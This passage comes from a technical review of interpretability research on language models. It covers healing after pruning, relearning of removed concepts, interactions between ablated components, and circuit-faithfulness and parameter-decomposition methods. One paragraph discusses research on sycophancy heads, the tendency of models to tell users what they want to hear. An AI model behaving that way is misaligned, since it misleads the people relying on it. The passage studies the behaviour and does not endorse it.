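| Part of every layer (Minitron) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Part of every layer (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Part of every layer (Sheared LLaMA) | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Single weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
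| Single weights (SparseGPT) | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

In every row, the healed networks scored higher than fresh ones trained on the same 50 billion tokens, so they kept something useful from the original network. But in the first row, the healed network scored 30 points above guessing and the fresh one 26, so new learning alone could account for nearly seven eighths of the healed network's score above guessing. The advantage shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more layers, and had nearly vanished when only 2 of the 32 were left.

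After training on all 250 billion tokens, fresh networks overtook those that had lost whole layers, but not those that had lost single weights. Xu and colleagues conclude that removing single weights preserves knowledge that extra training can't fully replace, while more data can supply anything that survives coarser cuts. Their results only partly fit this conclusion, because networks pruned with FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which also remove coarse pieces, stayed ahead of the fresh ones. The gaps in the last two columns are all two points or less. The eight tests include no mathematics problems or long answers, so they can't settle whether Shrestha and colleagues' models were damaged or just too shallow.

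### Where a removed concept returns

Cutting layers affects many abilities at once, which makes it hard to see where any one of them comes back. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried to remove a single concept, the names of places. They used three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, which they had trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The experiment had three steps:

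1. Rank all neurons by how differently they respond to place names and to other words.
2. Set the weights of the top half to zero.
3. Train the model on the labelling task again, and repeat the ranking every few epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

F1 combines the labels' false alarms and missed names into a score between 0 and 1. In DistilBERT, the removal lowered F1 from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining raised it to 0.915, a recovery fraction of 0.98.

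The results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret because the intact model had evidently not finished learning the task and would probably have improved with the same extra training. F1 fell from 0.434 to 0.385 after removal, then rose to 0.454 after two epochs of retraining and 0.507 after eight, which gives recovery fractions of 1.4 and 2.5.

Lo and colleagues also removed the same number of neurons from DistilGPT2 at random. This did more damage, lowering F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, and the model had regained only half of the lost performance after two epochs. They take the slower recovery as a sign that rapid relearning is specific to concept neurons. A simpler explanation is that the model had more performance to recover. If a random half of the neurons matters more than the selected half, the selected neurons can't have been the ones DistilGPT2 depended on most.

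In DistilBERT, the concept seemed to move to earlier layers. The last layer held 22% of the most place-sensitive neurons before the removal and 9% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers. The neurons that acquired the concept had often responded to something related before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded to a mixture that included "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, it responded most strongly to "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight, "Bronze" was again among its top words. It had apparently added the new concept to its old one. Lo and colleagues caution that a neuron's old and new concepts are only loosely related.

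The layer figures exaggerate how much moved because they come from a ranking. When the highest-ranked neurons are removed, others move up even if retraining hasn't changed them. A neuron can also respond to place names without the model using it. Removing the new place-sensitive neurons from the retrained model would show whether the recovered ability depends on them.

The speed of the recovery matters wherever in the network it occurs. Lo and colleagues warn that if someone deletes neurons to remove a dangerous ability from a model, ordinary fine-tuning may bring that ability back.

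### The same score from the same mechanism?

A restored score doesn't show that the old mechanism has returned. To check, researchers have to know the mechanism before the removal and look for it again after retraining. This is possible in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which attention heads complete the Mary and John sentences.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, damaged those heads through training instead of removal. They trained the model on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell from 3.55 to −11.06. They then retrained the model on correct sentences and traced the circuit again. Performance recovered, and the original heads had resumed their roles. Head 9.9, for example, again attended to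 the right name and copied it, more strongly than before the damage. The same happened in a second task, completing a span of years with a later year.

The first control was the undamaged model, also trained on correct sentences. After three epochs its logit difference was 11.56, its existing heads had become stronger, and at least one backup head had turned into a regular name-copying head. The extra strength after recovery therefore probably came from practice on the task and had little to do with the damage.

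The negative heads normally lower the right name's logit. After the training on wrong endings, they lowered the repeated name's logit instead, which surprised Chhabra and colleagues. McDougall and colleagues had described such a head as suppressing whatever word earlier components predict. That description would have led us to expect the change, because the model now predicted the repeated name.

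However, these heads were never removed. Training had changed their weights and further training reversed the change, which may be much easier than rebuilding a deleted mechanism. The layer-cutting experiments did remove parts, but they compared scores before and after retraining and did not trace mechanisms.

Work on distillation suggests that networks can produce similar outputs through different mechanisms. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) reports that when a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, it reorganises the larger model's circuits and often arrives at similar outputs by other means. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trained small models to match the larger model's components as well as its outputs. These models acquired mechanisms like the larger model's and outperformed models trained on outputs alone. In both papers the small model is a separate network, so the results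 show only what could happen in a network retrained after losing a component.

Swapping layers between two versions of a network is a cruder comparison, but it works on larger models. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) took a Llama model whose reasoning had improved through distillation and replaced distilled layers with the original ones. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most six percentage points, mostly for early and middle layers, so the old and new layers remained largely interchangeable. The same swap could be used after healing, where putting back the unhealed version of each layer in turn would show which layers account for the recovery.

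### What healing implies about separate parts

Quick recovery after retraining is weak evidence that the removed part was separate from the rest of the network. Suppose an early component doubles a signal that every later component uses. Removing it halves the signal they all receive, and the output may be nonsense. Yet retraining can fix this by doubling one set of weights elsewhere, so the network can recover quickly even though the removed part affected all the later ones. Some of the damage from cutting layers may be of this kind, which would explain why retraining on so few tokens restores text prediction.

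The amount of retraining a network needs to recover from losing a component depends largely on how much information the component held and how much of it survives elsewhere. Slow recovery therefore doesn't show that the component was entangled with the rest of the network. For example, a component that only stores 10,000 telephone numbers is as separate as a part can be, because removing it harms no other ability. But the rest of the network has no information about the numbers, so the model can relearn them only by seeing all of them again.

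The location of the repair should be better evidence than its duration, because a few parts should account for the recovery if networks are separable. But ordinary training adjusts every weight it is allowed to, whether or not the repair requires it, so widespread changes after retraining don't support the holists. The return of the original attention heads in GPT-2 small fits the idea of separable parts, but this was in a small model on two narrow tasks, and nothing had been removed.

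A fairer test would retrain only a small group of components, chosen in advance, and compare the recovery with that from retraining random groups of the same size. The results would support holism if the lost ability returned readily when the whole network was retrained, but could not be restored by retraining any small group or by training a new component in place of the removed one.

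## Removing parts in combination and keeping a few alone

A part removed on its own can look useless only because another part can do its job, as with the four interchangeable neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. To learn how parts depend on each other, researchers have to remove several together. They can also keep a small group of parts and ablate everything else.

### Three circuits with two parts

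Let E(A) be the fall in some output when we remove A, and E(A,B) the fall when we remove A and B together. The interaction of the two parts is

interaction = E(A,B) − E(A) − E(B)

The interaction between parts A and B is zero if the effects of removing each alone add up to the effect of removing both. Three tiny circuits each output 10 when intact. An OR gate outputs 10 as long as A or B is present, and an AND gate outputs 10 only if both are. In the cancelling pair, the output starts at 10, A adds 5 and B subtracts 5.

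| Circuit | E(A) | E(B) | E(A,B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| AND gate | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Cancelling pair | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one part at a time is misleading in all three cases. In the OR gate, both parts look useless, but deleting both would lose the whole output. In the AND gate, each part seems to supply all 10, so the credit adds up to 20. In the cancelling pair, both parts look important, but removing both leaves the circuit's output unchanged.

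The cancelling pair has no interaction only because we kept the minus sign. KL divergence and many other measures count any change as positive, which would give the pair a score of 0 − 5 − 5 = −10, the same as the AND gate. The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the perplexity is 10, removing either A or B alone doubles it, and removing both quadruples it. The rises are then 10, 10 and 30, so the interaction is 30 − 10 − 10 = 10, but on a logarithmic scale it would be zero.

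An interaction alone is not evidence for holism, because anyone who knows the rule for the OR gate can predict its whole row in the table. Interactions become a problem when there are too many to describe, or when nobody knows where they are.

### Coping with the number of combinations

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, few enough to test them all. But its 36,864 MLP neurons form about 680 million pairs, and its heads form more than 10⁴³ possible groups of all sizes. Testing pairs can also miss larger groups that matter. Removing any two of the four critical neurons in Llama raised perplexity by less than 2, so testing every pair would have given little warning that removing all four would make the model collapse.

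The Shapley value takes larger groups into account. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose we remove all *n* parts of a network in some order, and note how much damage each removal adds. A part's Shapley value is the average damage it adds over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ E(S and i) − E(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of parts other than *i*, and |S| is the number of parts in the group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part *i*.

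For example, let A and B form an OR gate worth 6, and let C add 3 on its own:

| Order of removal | Damage added by A | Damage added by B | Damage added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Single removals would have given 0, 0 and 3, which misses two thirds of the output. The Shapley values add up to the full 9.

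A real network has too many possible orders to try them all, so the usual method is to sample. We shuffle the parts, remove them in that order, record what each one adds, and repeat. In the example, A adds either 0 or 6, and after 100 shuffles the estimate of its value would typically be off by about 0.3.

Shapley values don't show which parts depend on which. If two parts form an AND gate worth 6, each gets a value of 3, just as it would if the parts were independent and worth 3 each. Shapley values also rely on measurements of some very damaged networks, because on average half of the other parts are already missing when a part is removed. We may learn little about an intact transformer from one that has lost half its heads.

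Searching for backups takes less work if we already know which parts do a job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the known parts and then tests how much more each remaining head matters than before. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name-copying heads one at a time lowered the logit difference by a total of 0.30, and removing them together lowered it by 0.28. Their effects therefore look almost additive, and testing only these three heads would show no sign of redundancy. But adding the backup heads to the group made its effects strongly non-additive, while those of a random group of the same size were close to additive.

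### Interactions in trained networks

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the clearest picture of where interactions occur. It studies a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, and tests all 15 pairs of six important attention heads. For one pair in the first layer, removing each head separately lowered the logit difference by a total of 2.24, but removing both together lowered it by only 0.73, an interaction of −1.51. A pair in the next layer had an interaction of −1.50. Pairs with one head from each layer were close to additive. In a table, these interactions would look much like Simon's nearly decomposable system, with large entries inside the blocks and small ones between them.

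The paper calls the negative interactions "redundancy", which is confusing because a redundant pair like the OR gate has a positive interaction. The two drops add up to 2.24, so at least one of them is 1.12 or more. Removing both heads therefore did less damage than removing the more important one alone. The heads look more like two parts that work together, where one does harm if the other is missing, than like two copies of the same part.

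*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same label for a similar result in medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, removing attention heads and important MLP parts together did 24% less damage than the total damage from removing each separately. The other models had much smaller interactions, and the paper does not interpret these because nobody has replicated them.

Other work finds joint effects larger than the sum of the individual effects. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Removing the ten most important heads together did 0.96 times the summed damage of removing each alone for one kind of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times for two others, which the paper takes as a sign that the heads depend on each other. But it measures damage by KL divergence, which can produce such ratios even when the heads are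 independent. Suppose a model gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and removing either of two independent heads shifts the difference between the words' logits by 1. Removing one head gives a KL divergence of 0.12, and removing both gives 0.43, or 1.8 times the sum.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports that components in different layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model interact too strongly to ignore, though this is based on only a handful of examples. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed groups of heads from six models and measured how well the models could still continue a repeated sequence. The damage was not additive there either, which the paper attributes to redundancy.

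Some researchers estimate how much heads overlap without removing them together. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks heads by how much information they carry jointly rather than separately. Disturbing the top quarter did more damage than disturbing random heads, but that comparison doesn't show whether the damage exceeded the sum of the separate effects. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes a quantity related to the Shapley value from the information that heads share, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing them.

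Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for logic gates in the connections between GPT-2 small's components. They assigned connections that matter only when we break a working run to AND gates, those that matter only when we restore a broken run to OR gates, and those that matter in both cases to "ADDER" gates, which sum their inputs. As expected, removing two connections into an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two into an ADDER gate did much more.

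On the Mary and John task, the OR gates almost always received connections from heads with the same function, and the AND gates usually received them from heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than the other two kinds. We can't tell how common each kind is, because one search method found about as many connections of each kind, while another found mostly ADDER connections.

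Strong interactions seem to occur mostly within small groups of parts that do related work. This favors studying parts separately over holism. But researchers chose nearly all of these parts because they mattered for some narrow task, and none of these measurements covers every pair of components on ordinary text.

### Keeping a circuit and ablating the rest

A circuit is a group of components thought to carry out a particular behaviour. If they do, the behaviour should survive when we ablate everything else. Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads this way and set three standards that later work has often adopted. They write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's, measured with the other heads fixed at their averages.

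The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the full model's score and the circuit's score, is small. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness isn't enough, because a model might run two identical circuits in parallel and need only one of them. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, yet a description of only one would leave out half of the mechanism. So Wang and colleagues also require completeness, which means that the circuit and the model should still match after losing the same parts:

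|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every group K in the circuit

If C is one of the two parallel circuits and K is all of C, then C without K is empty and can't do the task. The model without K can still do the task using the other circuit, so the gap is large and C fails.

Finally, a minimal circuit has no unnecessary parts. For every part, there must be some group K such that removing the part along with K gives a different score from removing K alone. The test needs K because when two circuits work in parallel, a part of one affects the score only once the other is removed. All the heads passed, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

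The completeness test gave worse results. Twenty-six heads form about 67 million groups, too many to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random groups, whole classes of heads, and groups built one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random groups and the classes gave small gaps. The groups built one head at a time gave gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the difference between a working model and one with no preference between the names.

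A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1, so it matched the model better than the full circuit did, but random removals quickly showed that it was incomplete. Chen and colleagues point out that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one connection into each OR gate. A search that rewards small circuits will therefore tend to leave out the backups.

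When Wang and colleagues tested the 26 heads, they also left all the MLP layers running, and the model can't do the task without those layers.

### Causal scrubbing

Keeping only a circuit tests which parts matter but not what they do. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tests both. It starts from a hypothesis about what each part represents and replaces every activation that, if the hypothesis is right, could change without affecting the result.

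Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to answer "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. Our hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two checks, and part C, which also feeds D, is irrelevant. The procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Choose an input, such as (5, 6, 7). The right answer is "yes".
2. D should carry only the answer, so choose another input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4), and aim for its value of D.
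3. For A, choose an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) in having a first number above 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, choose one whose second number is not above 3, such as (1, 2, 6). For C, choose any input at random.
4. A should depend only on the first number, so give it the 9 and take its other two numbers from a random input. Give B the 2 and random numbers for the rest.
5. Compute D from these values of A, B and C, and compare the network's output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).
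6. Repeat for many inputs and average the results.

None of the original numbers is left. If the network still performs as well as before, the features named in the hypothesis are enough to explain its performance. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, so it is harder to confirm.

Redwood tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets in a sequence are balanced. Scores ran from 0% for random labels to 100% for the intact model. One hypothesis, about how two heads check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, scored 88%. Another, about how a third head checks the nesting, scored 84%. The two hypotheses together scored 72%.

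Redwood also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the current token earlier in the text and copying what came next. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the performance. The figure rose to 86% after several additions to the account, one of which let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

A hypothesis can get a high score and still be wrong. If it leaves out parts that oppose the behaviour, like GPT-2 small's negative heads, scrubbing scrambles their output and performance improves. This improvement can hide the loss from scrambling other parts that the hypothesis also missed. The method also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

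Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, later wrote in a comment that the main results had been negative, that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and that this had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked fairly well on toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

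### Scores that depend on the method

Faithfulness scores depend heavily on details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, repeated the test behind Wang and colleagues' 87% score with small changes. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score considerably. Using values from other prompts as replacements, instead of averages, lowered it, as did ablating at all token positions instead of specific ones. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the original claim, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

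The circuit's score even depended on whether the percentages were calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But if we calculate the percentages first, they are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gave the lower score. Their average also doesn't show how widely the scores varied between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

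Some of the variation is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program, so its correct circuit should be beyond dispute. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting it to zero destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that ablation, but not when it is replaced with its value from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this network, but all of them found the circuit perfectly once the search and the reference circuit were based on the same ablation.

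Likewise, someone who wants the Mary and John circuit to include the parts that make the network predict a name at all should replace removed parts with zeros. Replacing them with averages preserves that prediction and tests only which name the network chooses. But this difference in purpose doesn't justify a score that changes with the order of averaging.

Other circuits have equally odd scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's, and two circuits in a Gemma model whose logit differences were 0.07 and 0.23 times the full model's. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal statistical tests to six published circuits. Two of them matched the model about as well after losing 20% of their connections, so they were far from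 minimal.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Fixing every detail of the test would still not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could run every possible sub-network on its own. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the logic gates that its neurons could represent, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per sub-network.

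One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5.

Both descriptions of that neuron are true, so they conflict less than you would expect from the total. The 85 circuits may also not be 85 separate mechanisms. If a network had seven interchangeable paths, any selection of one or more would work, giving 127 faithful circuits, but only the circuit with all seven would be complete. Méloux and colleagues did not require completeness when they counted circuits, and they suggest that stricter criteria might help.

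Méloux and colleagues also found that the problem grew with network size. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they perform many tasks. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers accept that large models may behave differently, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears should show why.

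In GPT-2 small, at least some of the ambiguity comes from the search method. Chen and colleagues ran each method 30 times with different random seeds and compared the circuits it found. They then repeated this with a search that both breaks the network's working runs and restores its broken ones, which lets it find every connection into an OR gate. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, this reduced the average difference between two circuits by about 90 connections for one method and 22 for another. The original circuits had differed partly because each kept a different one of several interchangeable connections.

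### Predicting something new

A circuit passes a faithfulness test if it still produces the behaviour on the tested prompts when the rest of the network's activations are replaced with their averages. Researchers can then study its parts in isolation to learn how it produces the behaviour under those conditions. The intact model may also use other parts, because if either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, as in an OR gate, a circuit containing only one of them can pass. A failed test is evidence against the proposed circuit, but a different choice of parts or a better description of them might still succeed.

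An account of a network's parts is more convincing if it predicts something that wasn't used to find them. According to Wang and colleagues' account, GPT-2 small picks the right name by detecting which name occurs twice and choosing the other, so repeating both names should cause more errors. They tried short passages in which John and Mary visit a store, an extra sentence mentions Mary again, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

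The same account did not predict the results of the worst combinations of removals, where the behavior of the circuit and the model diverged almost completely. One of the most closely studied circuits in any language model has therefore passed a test on new sentences but failed one on new combinations of its own parts. A holist can fairly cite that failure, but it came from a search for the worst cases and did not occur with random combinations.

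## Finding or training parts that can be removed cleanly

The circuit Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John sentences consists of attention heads. Heads may be the wrong parts to remove, because a single head or neuron can serve several separate functions. Some researchers therefore look for better parts in existing networks, while others change the training so that the network develops parts that can be removed cleanly.

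### Clusters of neurons and masks over weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each weight is a line whose strength is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. They looked for groups of neurons with strong lines inside and weak lines between them, which is Simon's idea of near-decomposability applied to weights. The standard score for such a grouping is the normalised cut:

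n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of the lines leaving the group) / (total strength of the lines at each of its neurons)

Suppose lines of strength 9 join A₁ to A₂ and B₁ to B₂, and lines of strength 1 join A₁ to B₁ and A₂ to B₂. Grouping the As together and the Bs together gives 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Grouping A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂ gives 18/20 + 18/20 = 1.8, which is much worse.

Filan and colleagues found that trained networks usually divide into clusters better than they did before training, and often better than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

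The calculation uses only the weights, not data, so a cluster may not have a function of its own. Two weakly linked clusters may both take part in every task, and a strong line has no effect on inputs that leave its first neuron inactive. The strengths of the lines are also partly arbitrary. If a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, we can multiply its incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. This changes the graph but not the function the network computes.

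In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) started from functions instead. They froze a trained network's weights, gave each weight an on-off switch, and trained the switches so that the network could do one chosen task with few weights. The weights left on are a candidate module for that task. They found that common networks fail to reuse modules, so a network that needs the same operation in two places may learn it twice. Such a network can still have separable parts, but the duplication makes a full description of it longer.

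Both methods sort existing neurons or weights into groups, so neither can divide a neuron or a weight that serves two functions.

### Weights as a sum of rank-one pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices of the same size. They train these simpler matrices so that the model needs only a few of them for any one token, and call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

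Each piece has rank one, so it reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. The network in the earlier example stored sentiment *s* and formality *f* as *s* + *f* in neuron 1 and *s* − *f* in neuron 2. We can split its weights into two pieces. One reads *s* and adds it to both neurons, and the other reads *f*, adds it to neuron 1 and subtracts it from neuron 2. If *s* is 6 and *f* is 2, the pieces write (6, 6) and (2, −2), which add up to the original network's (8, 4). Removing the formality piece leaves (6, 6), from which the later layers read a sentiment of 6 and a formality of 0. If a text's formality is already 0, the formality piece writes (0, 0), so removing it doesn't affect the network's output.

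Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and training has to find a useful one. For each batch of text, VPD does the following:

1. Run the intact model and save its output.
2. Have a second network predict the causal importance *g* of every piece at every token. An importance of 0 means that the piece can be removed without changing the output, and 1 means that it has to stay.
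3. Multiply each piece by a mask *m* between *g* and 1. A piece with an importance of 0.3 keeps at least 30% of its strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 may keep all, some or none of it.
4. Run the model with the masked weights, W′ = m₁P₁ + m₂P₂ + …, and compare its output with the saved one.
5. Adjust the pieces and the second network to reduce a loss, and repeat.

The loss has five terms:

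- the KL divergence between the two outputs when the masks are random
- the same divergence when a search has chosen the masks to make it as large as possible
- the total importance of all the pieces
- an extra penalty on pieces that are important for many tokens, which encourages training to split a piece that combines unrelated functions
- the size of the leftover, which is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the pieces

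If the loss measured only the outputs, the second network could give every piece an importance of 1, and nothing would be removed. The penalty on total importance prevents this.

VPD had two predecessors. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), each piece covered the whole network and took up as much memory as the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced rank-one pieces and random masks. Both methods recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks. VPD mainly adds the adversarial search and the penalty on frequently used pieces.

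### Why every combination has to work

It may seem enough to check that the output stays the same when all the unimportant pieces are removed at once. A layer that simply doubles its input shows why this isn't enough. Its only weight is 2, and a single piece of 2 describes it correctly. A false description has three pieces, 2, 2 and −2, which add up to the same weight. It claims that only the first piece matters on English texts and only the second on French ones. On an English text, the second and third pieces therefore count as unimportant:

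| Pieces removed on an English text | Remaining weight |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Both unimportant pieces | 2 |
| Only the −2 | 4 |
| Only the second 2 | 0 |

The false description passes the first two tests because the two supposedly unimportant pieces cancel each other out, like the cancelling pair in the earlier table of circuits, but it fails the other two. To pass all four on every text, it would have to count all three pieces as important everywhere, making its total importance three times that of the correct description.

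In the extreme case, a decomposition could invent a separate piece for every text in the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this would reproduce every output perfectly but describe nothing about the model. The stricter requirement rules out such a decomposition and also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second, a model with both sets should handle both texts, because the extra pieces are harmless wherever they are unimportant.

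Nobody can test every combination of masks, and random combinations can miss the harmful ones. Suppose 100 pieces count as unimportant, and half of them each add 0.1 to a logit while the other half each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. Removing only the 50 pieces that add to the logit lowers it by 5. VPD looks for harmful combinations with gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the masks in the direction that increases the error.

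The same example suggests that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. A hundred effects of 0.1 that normally cancel may be noise, but a thorough search can find ablations that make them add up, and a good description then fails. Using one set of masks for a whole batch of texts limits the search, because it can't exploit the noise on each text separately. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require, but they suggest requiring enough to cover the ablations that someone might realistically want to perform.

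### The pieces of a small language model

The team applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text in the usual way. They split its 24 weight matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, into 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 of them were live, meaning they were important at least occasionally. On average, 205 of the live pieces (2.1%) were important for any one token.

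This makes the description of a single token short, but not the description of the model. Each piece consists of two vectors, which together hold 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix. All the live pieces therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the weights they describe. These totals do not contradict Hendrycks and Hiscott's point that no short explanation can cover a whole model.

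The next table shows how well the model predicts text when only some of its pieces remain. The perplexities are *e* raised to the losses that Bushnaq and colleagues report. The last column shows what share of its original training the intact model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| What remains | Perplexity | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The intact model | 15.0 | 100% |
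| All pieces, without the leftover | 15.2 | 82% |
| Pieces under random masks | 17.1 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 18.9 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 20.5 | 8% |

The missing pieces evidently contribute to the model's performance, even though a rise from 15 to 19 seems modest for a model running on about 2% of its live pieces. Improvement slows late in training, and the intact model needed the last 88% of its training to get from 18.9 to 15.0. The reduced model therefore performs about as well as the intact one did after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one published figure to compare this with, 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by a sparse autoencoder, but GPT-4 is so much larger that the comparison means little.

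Adversarial masks did far more damage. The KL divergence from the intact model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. If the intact model were certain of the next token, these divergences would correspond to the altered model giving that token a probability of 44%, 2% and less than 10⁻¹⁷, respectively. Removing some combinations of "unimportant" pieces therefore destroys the output, so the decomposition fails its own strictest test. The Mary and John circuit also held up under random removals but not under the worst ones.

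#### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate an MLP layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. For the same number of active parts, VPD worsened predictions less, under all three ways of counting the parts. However, they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When they gave both methods the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it still performed better when tested on an objective it wasn't trained for.

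Transcoders used more features when more were available, often by splitting a general feature into narrower ones. But VPD used about the same number of pieces, roughly 6,500 to 7,000 by a stricter count, whether it had half or four times as many available as in the main experiment. If that number depended only on the method's settings, we would expect it to rise with the number available.

#### Functions spread over several heads

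Most pieces of the attention matrices span several heads. In the second layer, for example, one query piece and one key piece make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces changed the average attention very little. A researcher who could remove only whole heads would have found this behaviour spread across several of them, as happened with the name information in GPT-2 small.

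Some pieces also seem to act independently. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 54.7%. Removing one MLP piece lowers this to 15.8%, removing another lowers it to 24.3%, and removing both lowers it to 4.6%. In log-odds, the separate drops of 1.86 and 1.33 add up to 3.19, close to the joint drop of 3.22, so the two pieces barely interact even though the earlier one feeds into the same pathway as the later one. This is only one pair on one prompt, so it illustrates what separable parts would look like but doesn't show that they are common.

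#### Editing one piece by hand

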